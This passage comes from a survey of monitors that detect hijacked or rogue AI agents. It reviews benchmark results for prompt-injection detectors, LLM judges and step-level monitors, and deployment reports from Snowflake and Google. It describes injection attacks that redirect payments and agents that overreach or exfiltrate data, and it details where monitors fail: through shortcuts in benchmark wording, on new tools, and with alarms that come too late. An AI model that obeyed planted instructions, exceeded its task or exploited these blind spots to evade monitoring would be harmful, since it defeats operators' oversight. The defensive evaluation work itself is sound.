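where z_A holds the tool counts, z_B the behavioural features, w_A and w_B their weights, and b a constant. The model standardises each count by subtracting its training average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose a payment tool occurs once per trajectory on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A trajectory without it gets a value of (0 − 1)/0.5 = −2, and if the tool's weight is −0.4, this adds 0.8 to the score. When every tool is new, all the counts are zero and all these contributions arrive together, which happened in no training trajectory.

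When the researchers removed a whole domain and its tools from training, the combined contribution was 1.65 to 1.90, which multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by five to seven. This contribution is the same for every trajectory, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it pushes many normal ones over the threshold. The ranking gets worse because the model learned its behavioural weights alongside the tool counts, and without the counts those weights work less well than the ones the behaviour model learned by itself.

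The sequence model represents each tool as a learned list of numbers and has one extra list for "unknown tool". Since no training trajectory contained an unknown tool, the model never learned useful values for that list. Normal trajectories in the held-out domains scored 6.5 points higher on average than those in training. When the tools were familiar, the difference was 0.5 points.

Dropout fixes this by hiding some tools during training. The researchers replaced each tool name with "unknown tool" with probability 0.2 and left the trajectory's label unchanged. If the hidden call is the email that sends out a supplier list, for example, the trajectory still counts as an attack, so the model has to learn from the remaining calls and the behavioural features. It also learns suitable values for the unknown tool. For the tool-count model, the researchers added a second copy of the training data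 with every tool count set to zero. With dropout, the sequence model performed no worse on familiar tools. As coverage fell, its false-positive rate stayed almost level, but its AUROC still dropped to 0.794.

The step-embedding model did better on new domains, with an AUROC of 0.904 to 0.959, compared with 0.639 to 0.736 for the sequence model without dropout. Its embeddings can place a new tool called refund_payment close to a familiar one called issue_refund. However, the threshold from training failed. The false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to as much as 10.6% in three domains, and recall fell to 34.5% in banking and 62.0% in email.

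An operator can reset a threshold using unlabeled local trajectories, but this doesn't improve the ranking. After the researchers reset the threshold with 200 trajectories, the tool-count model still flagged 22% to 31% of normal ones on average. At an attack rate of 2%, the sequence model caught only 12% to 27% of hijacks.

The rankings crossed near 50% coverage, but that figure may not apply elsewhere. AgentDrift's five domains have no tools in common, which is a more extreme difference than most changes an operator would make. A similar test that held out parts of AgentDojo, the study's other benchmark, did not consistently reproduce the reversal between the tool-count and behaviour models.

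Abbasi and colleagues found that recall could drop sharply when they changed a feature of the record that attackers control. They did not test attackers who adapt to a monitor.

### From AgentDrift to AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated office, Slack workspace, travel agency and bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file. Each attack plants instructions that give the agent a second goal, such as sending money to the attacker. Combining the tasks and goals within each setting produces 629 test cases. Code checks whether the attacker's goal was met, for example by looking at which transfers took place. The designers did not use a language model for this because the planted instructions might fool it too.

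Abbasi and colleagues used recorded AgentDojo runs from five language models. After removing runs with fewer than two tool calls, they had 2,294 hijacked trajectories and 392 normal ones. Only 7 of the 67 tools also occur in AgentDrift, and tool coverage was 7.5%. They tested the monitors trained on AgentDrift. They also trained new versions on AgentDojo and tested them on user tasks that were not in the training data.

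| Monitor | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on other AgentDojo tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Tool-count model | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence model | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step-embedding model | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word model | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the monitors trained on AgentDrift did better than guessing. The tool-count model flagged 22.4% of normal runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones. The control in the second column shows that most of these monitors can learn to tell AgentDojo's hijacks from its normal runs, so the poor transfer doesn't mean that their inputs lack the necessary information.

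Surface features of the text help explain the gap. In AgentDrift's training data, the number "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary trajectories and 85% of resisted attacks, but in fewer than 5% of hijacks and none of the hard negatives. Many other words are also unevenly distributed, because the generator used a different template for each category. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appears in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no normal run. A rule that checks only for these phrases has an AUROC of 0.998. But the phrases also appear in 94.7% of the attacks that failed, so the rule detects that an agent was exposed to an attack rather than that it was hijacked.

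New attacker goals were harder for some monitors than new user tasks. When the researchers trained the monitors on AgentDojo and tested them on attacker goals that were not in the training data, the behaviour, tool-count and sequence models had AUROCs of only 0.645 to 0.719. The word model still had an AUROC of 0.987, presumably because attacks with different goals used the same phrases.

The choice of negatives can also make failed transfer look like partial success. The AgentDojo recordings include 4,987 failed attacks. When the researchers counted these as negatives along with the normal runs, the AUROC of the transferred tool-count model rose from 0.473 to 0.626. The increase came from the low scores the model gave the failed attacks, and the model was no better at separating hijacks from normal runs.

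These results cover only one pair of benchmarks, in one direction. The two differ in tools, tasks, attacks and labels, and in whether the trajectories are synthetic, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the failure. One model, GPT-4o, produced 81.3% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs. Adjusting for this barely changed the tool-count model's result, but the findings may not hold for hijacks of other models. The step-embedding model is a reconstruction of DriftNet, whose code and weights are not public, so the original might transfer differently.

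Other studies report losses on new data, though some are smaller. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examines classifiers of malicious prompts on 18 datasets. Six of these contain only malicious examples and five only benign ones, so a classifier can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from. Abbasi and colleagues cite its finding that AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher when the datasets were mixed for training and testing than when the test dataset was left out of training. In *Trust No Tool* (2026), a trajectory monitor scored 84.2 on familiar data but 56.9 on a balanced set of unfamiliar data.

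*BraveGuard* (2026) had more success with transfer after training language models on generated trajectories of agents that operate computers. The best model had a recall of 95.2% and an F1 of 86.1% on ATBench, which has a different format, so training on synthetic data doesn't always prevent transfer. However, the published scores imply that this model flagged about 21% of safe trajectories. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be about 9%.

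### AlignmentCheck ranks well but raises too many alarms

AlignmentCheck is part of LlamaFirewall, a set of safeguards that Meta released for agents. At every step, it gives a language model the user's request and the record of actions so far, and prompts it to judge whether the newest action serves an aim that did not come from the user. It flags the trajectory if any answer is yes. In the version that Abbasi and colleagues tested, the model received the tool names and arguments but not the results, which contained the planted instructions.

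They ran the published prompt with the open model Llama 3.3 70B and with Claude Sonnet 5.5, without training either on AgentDrift or AgentDojo.

| Data and model | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Llama | 0.930 | 0.900 | 0.173 | 0.096 |
| AgentDojo, Claude | 0.934 | 0.883 | 0.038 | 0.320 |
| AgentDrift, Llama | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 |
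| AgentDrift, Claude | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.054 |

On AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck did far better than any monitor trained on AgentDrift. A likely reason is that comparing actions with the user's request is closer to the definition of a hijack than recognising a particular dataset's wording, although the experiment wasn't designed to prove this. AlignmentCheck also distinguished hijacks from failed attacks fairly well, flagging 6.3% of the failed attacks with Claude and 21.2% with Llama.

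Precision was still low. At a 2% attack rate on AgentDojo, fewer than one in ten alarms would be correct with Llama. With Claude, about a third would be correct, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 20% to 59%. On AgentDrift, Claude with the same prompt flagged nearly a third of the negatives, so a low false-positive rate on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a low one on another.

Meta's results in *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) support the same conclusion. On Meta's own benchmark of 300 normal and 300 malicious scenarios, recall was above 80% and the false-positive rate was below 4%. On recorded AgentDojo runs, AlignmentCheck reduced the share of successful attacks from 17.6% to 2.9%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 47.7% to 43.1%. The researchers counted a successful normal run as a failure if AlignmentCheck flagged it, so the drop means it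 flagged about one such run in ten. At these rates, if 2% of runs were attacks, about 15% of flagged runs would be attacks. Because Meta used AgentDojo, its developers may also have refined the prompt with that benchmark in mind, which would make the transfer result somewhat optimistic.

Flagging a whole trajectory because of one suspicious step increases false alarms. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) measured this effect in a monitor that looks for calls about to leak information. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of calls, 59% of episodes contained at least one flag. The figure would have been 69% if flags were independent, so their clustering within episodes reduced it only a little. The paper recommends setting a separate threshold for whole episodes if an alarm stops the agent.

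Long trajectories may also be a problem for LLM judges. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) lengthened trajectories from a bank transfer task. Beyond 30,000 tokens (the units in which language models process text), standard monitors scored harmless trajectories as more suspicious than malicious ones.

AlignmentCheck would probably miss the payment to account 31 in the invoice example. The user asked for a payment and the agent makes one. Leaving out tool results protects the judge from planted instructions, but without the result of look_up_supplier, the judge can't tell that the account is wrong.

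### Fifteen detectors that screen tool outputs

Many operators use a simpler safeguard, a small classifier that reads each tool output before the agent does and blocks it if it seems to contain planted instructions. Because these classifiers screen single outputs rather than trajectories, they can detect exposure to an attack but not whether the agent obeys the instructions. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen of these classifiers on three benchmarks.

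For AgentDojo, Liu replayed the tool calls that solve each user task, without a language model, to collect outputs that were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks, replayed the same calls, and labeled an output as injected if it differed from its harmless version. Searching for the attack's text would have been less reliable because AgentDojo reformats long passages.

Liu used the same method on τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, after planting attacks in product names. The third benchmark, BIPIA, has attacks in emails, tables and programming answers. The table below gives recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, while its last column uses each detector's default threshold.

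| Detector | Recall, BIPIA | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo tasks with a blocked output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 28.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The best detector on BIPIA was one of the worst on AgentDojo. Liu measured how well the detector rankings agreed across benchmarks using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For recall, Kendall's τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. Neither value was statistically significant. For false-positive rates on harmless tool outputs, agreement between AgentDojo and τ-bench was much higher, at 0.67.

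A detector's false alarm rate on ordinary text did not predict its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password change. An operator can measure the false alarm rate fairly easily by running the detector on the agent's own harmless outputs.

Training data explains some of the differences in recall. PIGuard's training set includes 1,116 examples from BIPIA, with attacks inside complete emails, tables and programming answers. It also includes 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine. Training on an attack's wording did not improve recall when the surrounding text was different. Horizon-Labs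 trained its detector on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and Liu found no overlap between the training sources examined and the three benchmarks.

All the attacks came from published collections, and Liu expects recall to be lower against attackers who adapt to a detector. Liu also set the 1% thresholds using the same harmless outputs as in the test, which favours the detectors. Apart from PIGuard, the detectors missed most of the BIPIA attacks that ask for an unrelated but harmless task.

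### Seven recommendations as a test protocol

Abbasi and colleagues make seven recommendations for evaluating trajectory monitors. Together they form a protocol that a researcher or operator can follow.

1. Report AUROC together with average precision and precision at a fixed threshold, for stated attack rates such as 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. Calculate these from the whole test set instead of discarding attacks until they are rare, which made one confidence interval about 2.5 times wider. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting unethical actions, already reports precision at a base rate of 8%. It calls a monitor informative if precision is at least 70% and it misses at most 25% of cases. A monitor that just met both limits would have a precision of only about 35% at a 2% attack rate.

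2. Describe the negatives. Give separate false-positive rates for ordinary trajectories, hard negatives and resisted attacks, and separate recall for each pattern of attack. For the invoice agent, this would show whether most of the false alarms come from refunds.

3. Report tool coverage for every division of the data, and include one in which many of the test tools are new.

4. Fix thresholds before looking at the test data, then report recall and the false-positive rate on each test set. If the monitor has an input for each tool and new tools are likely, train it with dropout.

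5. Include a simple monitor that uses the words in the trajectory. If it is nearly perfect, the benchmark may reveal the answer through its wording. Also change any cues that an attacker controls and measure the effect.

6. When testing on a second benchmark, train another version of the monitor on that benchmark as a control. If both versions fail, the inputs may be unsuitable. If only the transferred version fails, what it learned did not carry over. State whether resisted attacks count as negatives, since they can raise the score.

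7. Test released monitors and LLM judges in the same way, even if they need no training. Use their built-in decision rule at a stated attack rate, because a monitor can rank trajectories well and still raise mostly false alarms.

The protocol can reveal shortcuts in a benchmark but can't remove them. Abbasi and colleagues therefore ask benchmark designers to write hard negatives with the same templates as attacks, vary the wording of the attacks, and publish the prompts and scripts that generated the data. They also advise security teams to check a monitor's threshold on their own traffic before relying on its alarms. Their experiments scored only finished sessions, so they did not measure whether monitoring can prevent attacks.

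## Measurements of speed and of how early an alarm comes

A monitor can prevent harm only if its alarm comes before the harmful call runs. Developers often describe monitors as "real-time", but the term can refer to how long it takes to score a trajectory, how many steps the agent takes before the alarm, or whether the alarm comes before irreversible harm.

Suppose the agent's third call in the invoice hijack sends an instant payment to account 31, and two monitors can both detect that the account is wrong.

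| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Time per check | 2 ms | 700 ms |
| When it scores | After each call has run | Before each call runs |
| Step at which it raises the alarm | 3 | 3 |
| Payment | Already sent | Stopped |

Monitor A is 350 times faster than Monitor B, but it raises the alarm only after the money has gone. Monitor B adds 2.1 seconds to the task and stops the payment. In the loop example, an alarm on the sixth repeated look-up comes several steps late, but the delay does no lasting harm.

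### How long a check takes

Advani timed Trajectory Guard, a small neural network that scores plans, along with several alternatives. Dang timed both Praetor, the automaton that blocks unfamiliar calls, and Aegis, a firewall that checks calls one at a time.

| Monitor | Hardware | Unit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | CPU | One plan | Under 1 ms |
| Trajectory Guard | Nvidia T4 GPU | One plan | 32 ms |
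| Trajectory Guard | Intel Xeon CPU, 2.0 GHz | One plan | 161 ms |
| Three LLM judges | Remote services | One plan | 557, 603 and 735 ms |
| Phi-3-mini as a judge | Nvidia A100 GPU | One plan | 892 ms |
| Praetor | Cloud server, 16 virtual CPUs | One call | 2.2 ms (median) |
| Aegis | Cloud server, 16 virtual CPUs | One call | 8.2 ms (median) |

The two sets of times can't be compared directly, because Advani's are for checking a complete plan and Dang's are for checking a single call. The hardware also differs, and the remote judges' times include network delay. If an agent makes 20 calls, Praetor adds about 44 ms in total. A judge that takes 600 ms adds 0.6 seconds if it checks one plan at the start, but 12 seconds if it checks before each of the 20 calls.

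Even within one study, the hardware affects the comparison. Advani describes Trajectory Guard as 17 times faster than the fastest judge, but that figure is for a GPU, and on a CPU it is about 3.5 times faster. Network delay is probably not the main reason judges are slow, since Phi-3-mini was the slowest monitor despite running on a more powerful GPU than Trajectory Guard. The isolation forest was the fastest, but its precision was about the same as that of random alarms.

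Praetor's speed barely depended on how many tools the agent had. Over 10,000 consecutive calls, the median was 2.2 ms with 10 tools, 2.6 ms with 100 and 2.3 ms with 500. With 500 tools, 95% of calls took at most 4.2 ms. Aegis slowed from 8.2 to 65.0 ms. Praetor spends most of its time, about 1.6 ms, turning text arguments into embeddings.

### Which monitors researchers tested on unfinished work

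To stop a call, a monitor has to judge a partial trajectory. Many of the results in earlier sections come from complete ones.

| Monitor | Input in the tests | Could an alarm have stopped a call? |
|---|---|---|
| Praetor | Calls so far and the proposed call | Yes |
| StepGuard | Steps so far and the proposed action | Yes |
| Trajectory Guard | Complete plans | Only if the agent plans everything before acting |
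| TrajAD | Complete trajectories | No |
| DriftNet | Finished logs of 3 to 11 steps | No |
| The six monitors that Abbasi and colleagues tested | Finished sessions | No |

If an agent writes its whole plan in advance, Trajectory Guard could check the plan before anything runs. But most agents in this field choose each call after reading the last observation, so the full list of steps doesn't exist until the task is over.

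DriftNet's results may not hold for a running agent, because DriftNet uses later steps to interpret earlier ones. In the bank loan example, the correct label for the third step depends on whether the agent obeys the fake policy in the fourth, so it can't be determined from the first three steps alone. Pinjari and Saint-Germain describe DriftNet as a tool for auditing logs and acknowledge that it can't block an action before it runs.

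Monitors trained on complete trajectories may also mistake unfinished tasks for failed ones. For example, a missing payment would be a fault in a finished invoice session but is normal in one that has reached only the look-up.

### StepShield and the Early Intervention Rate

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measures when alarms come as well as whether they do. Its benchmark has 9,429 synthetic trajectories of coding agents, averaging 12.7 steps, which GPT-4o and Claude 3 wrote based on 127 patterns of real incidents. Some are "rogue", meaning the agent departs from its authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm, for example by copying passwords to an outside address or deleting a database. Each rogue trajectory is labelled with its first harmful step.

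If r is the first harmful step and d is the step at which a monitor first raises an alarm, the Early Intervention Rate (EIR) is

EIRₖ = (rogue trajectories with r ≤ d ≤ r + k) / (rogue trajectories with any alarm).

The default window, k, is three steps. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm on 8 of 10 rogue trajectories: 2 before the first harmful step, 4 within the window and 2 later. Its EIR is 4/8, or 0.5. Since the denominator leaves out missed attacks, a monitor that catches only one attack has an EIR of 1 if it catches that attack within the window. Multiplying EIR by recall gives the share of all rogue trajectories caught within the window, which is 0.4 in this example.

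Felicia and colleagues tested four monitors on 108 rogue and 108 clean trajectories. Each monitor received one step at a time, before the action ran, and only its first alarm counted.

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | EIR | Share of all rogue trajectories caught in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | 19% |
| 23 types of rule on files, networks and data | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | 2% |
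| LLM judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | 85% |
| Text patterns, with uncertain steps sent to the judge | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | 31% |

The text patterns had high recall, but their timing was no better than flagging a random step, which would give an EIR of 0.24. On average, their first alarm came five steps before the first harmful step. The researchers conclude that such patterns can't locate the moment an agent goes wrong. However, EIR counts only the first alarm, so a monitor with many false alarms is almost certain to score low. The patterns may also have matched the harmful step, but that match wouldn't count if a false alarm came earlier.

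The combined monitor filtered steps with the patterns first and sent only about a quarter of them to the judge. This cut the cost of monitoring by 74%, but the monitor kept many of the patterns' false alarms.

A judge based on o4-mini flagged only one of the 108 clean trajectories but missed 12% of the rogue ones. It caught 85% of the rogue trajectories within the window, about the same share as GPT-4.1-mini. With only one false alarm, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 5%.

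### How far StepShield's results generalise

The 216 test trajectories came from incident templates that the researchers had not used to develop the monitors. The attacks therefore differed in their details from those in the development data, but they belonged to the same six categories and came from the same kind of generator.

The judge did much worse on a larger set of 639 rogue and 639 clean trajectories.

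| Judge based on GPT-4.1-mini | 216 trajectories | 1,278 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95.4% | 62% |
| False-positive rate | 5.6% | 36.4% |
| EIR | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Share of all rogue trajectories caught in the window | 85% | 37% |

Felicia and colleagues attribute the difference to clean trajectories in the larger set that were unusually hard for the judge. This could explain the false alarms but not the lower recall, which depends only on rogue trajectories. With the first set of results, the company with 10,000 sessions and 100 attacks would catch 85 attacks within the window and interrupt about 550 normal sessions. With the second, it would catch 37 and interrupt about 3,600.

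EIR also depends on the length of the window. On the larger set, it was 0.34 with a window of one step and 0.91 with a window of ten, so 57% of the judge's alarms came two to ten steps after the first harmful step. Such an alarm could still stop an agent that is copying files one by one. It would be too late to stop a single payment, yet an alarm three steps after the payment would count as early under the default window.

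Three security engineers who reviewed 100 rogue trajectories reached a joint EIR of 0.92. The researchers describe the judge's EIR of 0.89 as close to human performance, but the engineers' trajectories came from the larger set, on which the judge scored 0.59. The engineers also reviewed no clean trajectories, so their false-positive rate is unknown.

The researchers also removed each category's examples from the judge's prompt in turn. On average, EIR was 0.02 lower than the average for all categories. They didn't compare each result with the same category's score when its examples were included, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the examples and may not show whether the judge can handle new categories.

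The judge's speed is uncertain too. One table lists the default version at 320 ms per step and another lists it at 710 ms, which would add about 4 or 9 seconds, respectively, to an average trajectory.

### Checking at intervals and rolling back

Checking less often saves time but can delay the alarm. Liu and colleagues designed TrajAD to check a running agent at fixed intervals and roll it back after an alarm. If TrajAD checks every five steps and the agent makes an error at step 7, the check after step 10 could detect the error and return the agent to its state after step 6 to try again. By then, the agent would already have run steps 7 to 10.

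If errors are equally likely at every step and the monitor never misses one, checking every c steps means that an average of (c − 1)/2 steps run between an error and its detection. In a 20-step session with a judge that takes 600 ms per check, checking every five steps instead of every step would cut the total judging time from 12 seconds to 2.4 seconds, but an average of two more steps would run before the monitor caught an error. The invoice agent would finish all three of its calls before the first check.

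Rollback also requires the monitor to find the right step. TrajAD identified and correctly described the faulty step in only 53.8% of cases. Rolling back to a point after the error leaves it in the agent's history, while rolling back further than necessary makes the agent repeat good work. Liu and colleagues tested detection and localisation on complete trajectories and did not measure whether agents recovered after a rollback.

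A hijack adds another difficulty because the planted instructions arrive before the first wrong action. In the invoice case, the first wrong action is the payment in step 3, but the agent read the instructions in step 1. If the agent goes back only to the end of step 2, the instructions are still in its context and the agent may obey them again. The system has to return to the point before the agent read the invoice, and then remove the planted text or keep the agent from reading it.

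Some actions can't be rolled back. An operator can restore a file or a database record from a saved copy, provided no other system has already acted on the change. But restoring the agent's state doesn't remove an email from someone else's inbox or return money from account 31. The company can ask the recipient to delete the email or the bank to recall the payment, but either request may fail. The monitor therefore needs to check calls like these before they run, even if it checks other steps only at intervals.

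*PolicyGuide* (2026) shows why checking only state-changing calls can fail. It treats a partial trajectory as valid if the agent could still finish the task in a way that complies with the operator's policy. A perfect checker that runs before every policy-relevant action can stop the first step that makes compliance impossible, but one that runs only before state-changing calls will miss that step whenever it is not such a call. For example, an agent might read out a supplier's bank details to a caller before verifying who is calling. This changes no record, but nothing the agent does afterwards can make the disclosure compliant.

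### Waiting for evidence or acting early

Evidence accumulates as the agent works. After the first step of the invoice hijack, a monitor can detect only that the agent has read planted text. An alarm this early leaves plenty of time to stop the payment, but it also interrupts agents that would have ignored the text. Sinha's probes had the same problem. By the time the agent proposes the payment, the monitor can compare account 31 with the one on file. A later alarm would be more certain, but it would come too late to prevent the payment.

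The right moment to act depends on the costs. Let q be the probability that the agent has been hijacked, H the cost of letting the next call run if it has, and C the cost of stopping legitimate work. Stopping the agent is worthwhile if qH > (1 − q)C, or

q > C / (C + H).

If a false alarm costs €10 of staff time and the payment is €1,240, the agent should stop when q exceeds 0.8%. If the next call is a look-up that could waste only one cent, it should stop only when q exceeds 99.9%. An operator should therefore stop the agent on weaker evidence before a payment than before a look-up. The calculation requires a realistic estimate of q, which a monitor's raw score may not provide.

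The attack rate can determine whether a monitor saves more money than its false alarms cost. Suppose the company's monitor has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and checks each payment before it runs. If 100 of 10,000 sessions are hijacked, the monitor saves €111,600 and its false alarms cost €4,950. If one is hijacked, it saves an average of €1,116 and its false alarms cost about €5,000.

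C also depends on what happens after an alarm. Praetor rejects the flagged call but leaves the session open, so the agent may still finish its task. A system that ended the session at the first alarm would stop every task that triggered one.

Sending suspicious calls to a person for review avoids wrongly refusing them but delays the work. *Token-Flow Firewall* (2026) tested several defences on 38 legitimate tasks. Its own defence, TokenWall, let 97.4% of them through and sent none to a person, though with so few tasks its true failure rate could be as high as 14%. Three of the other defences sent every task for human review, and a fourth sent two-thirds. Reviewers who are sent every task may also start approving requests without reading them, once they find that nearly all are harmless.

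## Observations from deployed monitors

When a company runs a monitor on its own agents, its staff review the alarms and learn what triggers the monitor in everyday work. Deployment reports can show how many sessions a monitor flags, how many of the flags are false and how much work they create for analysts. Companies can rarely count missed attacks, because staff seldom read sessions that raised no alarm. Companies also choose which figures to publish, and outsiders usually can't check them against the logs.

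### Snowflake's two-stage detector

Snowflake, a data storage and analysis software company, monitors its internal agents with a system called Dangerous Agent Activity Detection. The system looks for user-directed misuse, in which a person steers an agent towards something harmful, perhaps by spreading the goal across several innocent-looking requests. It also looks for agent overreach, in which an agent exceeds a legitimate task, for example by trying to break into another system while investigating an outage. Neither category is specifically about planted instructions, so Snowflake's results provide little evidence about indirect prompt injection.

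A small language model first screens every trajectory and dismisses those that look harmless. A larger reasoning model then examines the rest with added context, such as the user's role and permissions. Each stage returns a decision, the evidence for it, a short rationale and a confidence score. This design saves money because most trajectories go through only the small model, but the second stage can't catch attacks that the first one dismisses.

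The second stage needs information about users' permissions, but Snowflake doesn't want its models to read users' identities. Snowflake therefore replaces identities with aliases that last for one session, though authorised reviewers can still look up the real ones. If a final scan finds sensitive data that the redaction missed, the session fails instead of going to the model. The system also records model errors and malformed answers as failures, because treating them as verdicts of "harmless" would lower recall without anyone noticing.

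### What reviewers found in 610 flagged sessions

In October 2026, Snowflake published the results of a review of 610 sessions that the detector had flagged in a snapshot of internal data.

| Reviewers' verdict | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

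The confirmed share is 21/610, or about 3.4%. If every candidate and unresolved case were real, precision would be 49/610, or 8.0%. The weakest monitors in Abbasi and colleagues' tests had a precision of about 5% when 2% of sessions were attacks, so the low figure is roughly what one would expect from those tests when attacks are rare. Reviewers read about 29 sessions for each confirmed detection. Snowflake doesn't report how long this took, but at 15 minutes per session, each detection would take about seven hours.

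Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work that used the same methods as an attack, the real-world equivalent of hard negatives. Snowflake lists defensive security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks, analysis of system measurements and code optimisation. An agent that tests which files an account can open, for example, does what an intruder would do after stealing the account.

The model's confidence did not reliably indicate which flags were real. Reviewers compared the original request with the agent's actions and looked for evidence of authorisation to establish who had set the goal and whether the agent had stayed within its limits. They also checked whether anything of consequence had happened. The confirmed cases included misuse by users and agents that went beyond their instructions. Safeguards blocked some of the attempts, but others had real effects.

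Snowflake does not present these figures as the detector's accuracy in production. The detector had selected the sessions, and reviewers used conservative criteria to confirm cases, so they may have left some real ones unconfirmed. Snowflake plans to give the detector evidence about ownership, authorisation and requested scope before it escalates a case.

### How much context helps

Two trials suggest that such context can remove many false alarms. In the first, Snowflake ran the detector for three weeks on about 6,000 sessions from employees who attack the company's systems to test them. The detector initially found risky activity by every participant, but issued no alerts after accounting for what each was authorised to do. This shows that the second stage can recognise authorised attacks, but not whether the detector would flag a tester who exceeded their authorisation, since Snowflake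 doesn't say that anyone did.

The second trial covered about 12,000 trajectories from ordinary engineering staff. The detector flagged three people. One flag was correct, because an agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two were doing software development that resembled network enumeration, in which an intruder lists the machines on a network. One correct flag in three is a much better ratio than 21 in 610, but with so few flags, the true precision could be from about 1% to 91%. Counting people instead of sessions also makes the results harder to compare.

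The detector now processes about 18,000 trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36. If 3.4% of those were real, it would find about one real case a day, or one in roughly 15,000 trajectories. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different sets of data, but it suggests that real cases may be much rarer than the 1% or 2% that researchers often assume. If the detector found the same number of real cases, its false-positive rate would have to fall from about 0.2% to about 0.007% for half of its alarms to be real.

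Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure when real cases are this rare. If one trajectory in 15,000 were a real case, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 99.99%. Snowflake mentions an accuracy of 98.2% in its plans for a faster version but doesn't describe the test data.

### Why recall remains unknown

Snowflake's review covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show how many real cases the detector missed. If it missed M, its recall was

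21 / (21 + M).

Recall would be 100% if M were zero, 50% if M were 21 and 10% if M were 189, but the 610 flagged sessions would be the same in all three cases.

Small samples of unflagged sessions are unlikely to show how many cases a monitor misses. At a flag rate of 0.2%, 610 flags would come from about 305,000 sessions. If one in 10,000 of the unflagged sessions contained a missed case, there would be about 30 misses, and recall would be about 41%. An auditor who read 1,000 unflagged sessions chosen at random would have a 10% chance of finding any of them.

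Snowflake checked its trials for attacks that its detector had missed. Three reasoning models independently reviewed every trajectory, including those that the detector had judged harmless, and people reviewed the cases on which the models disagreed. This takes much less human work than having people read every trajectory, but it can't reveal an attack that all three models miss. Snowflake doesn't say how many missed attacks it found this way.

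An operator can also plant attacks and count how many the monitor catches, as in the company test of TraceAegis. Snowflake doesn't report which, if any, of its 21 confirmed cases differed from the examples its developers had in mind, so even these detections can't show how well the monitor handles novel attacks.

Alert counts without verdicts are even less informative. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a third party's unverified notes on a talk by Salesforce security staff, reports that the company's agent platform receives about 1.8 million prompts a day, from which an anomaly detector produces fewer than 30 alerts that need action. The notes describe this as a signal-to-noise ratio of about 60,000 to 1. But the ratio is only the number of prompts per alert, so a monitor that picked 30 prompts at random each day would have the same ratio.

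### Google's statistical first pass

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026, has three layers, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*. The first uses statistical methods and small machine-learning models to scan the logs for outliers. The second reasons about the flagged sessions and explains its verdicts, and the third examines individual tool calls and their parameters. The service is meant to detect tool misuse (including indirect prompt injection), abuse of permissions, endless loops, agents that abandon their role, and excessive use of computing resources. The service requires operators to log the agent's prompts and responses in full.

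Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of an agent with a tool named list_inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, each time with a different starting point, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. With 5,000 items, this would take 50 calls, none of which causes an error or breaks an explicit rule.

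The first layer flags the session because its calls are numerous and repetitive. A language model then processes the full exchange and classifies it as systematic copying of the catalogue by the user. It reports resource exhaustion with critical severity and a probability of 95%, and recommends measures such as limiting the user's rate of tool calls or requiring authorisation for bulk access.

An employee preparing a stock count might make the same 50 calls, so this pattern doesn't prove that the user is malicious. In Snowflake's review, most sessions that looked suspicious turned out to be authorised work. The verdict should therefore depend on what the user is allowed to do with the catalogue as well as on the pattern of calls.

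The 95% is a confidence score, which Google Cloud defines as the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly. It doesn't measure the detector's accuracy. An operator could test these scores by reviewing 200 findings with scores near 0.95 and checking whether about 190 were real. Google's overview doesn't report such a test or give any precision, recall or false-positive rate.

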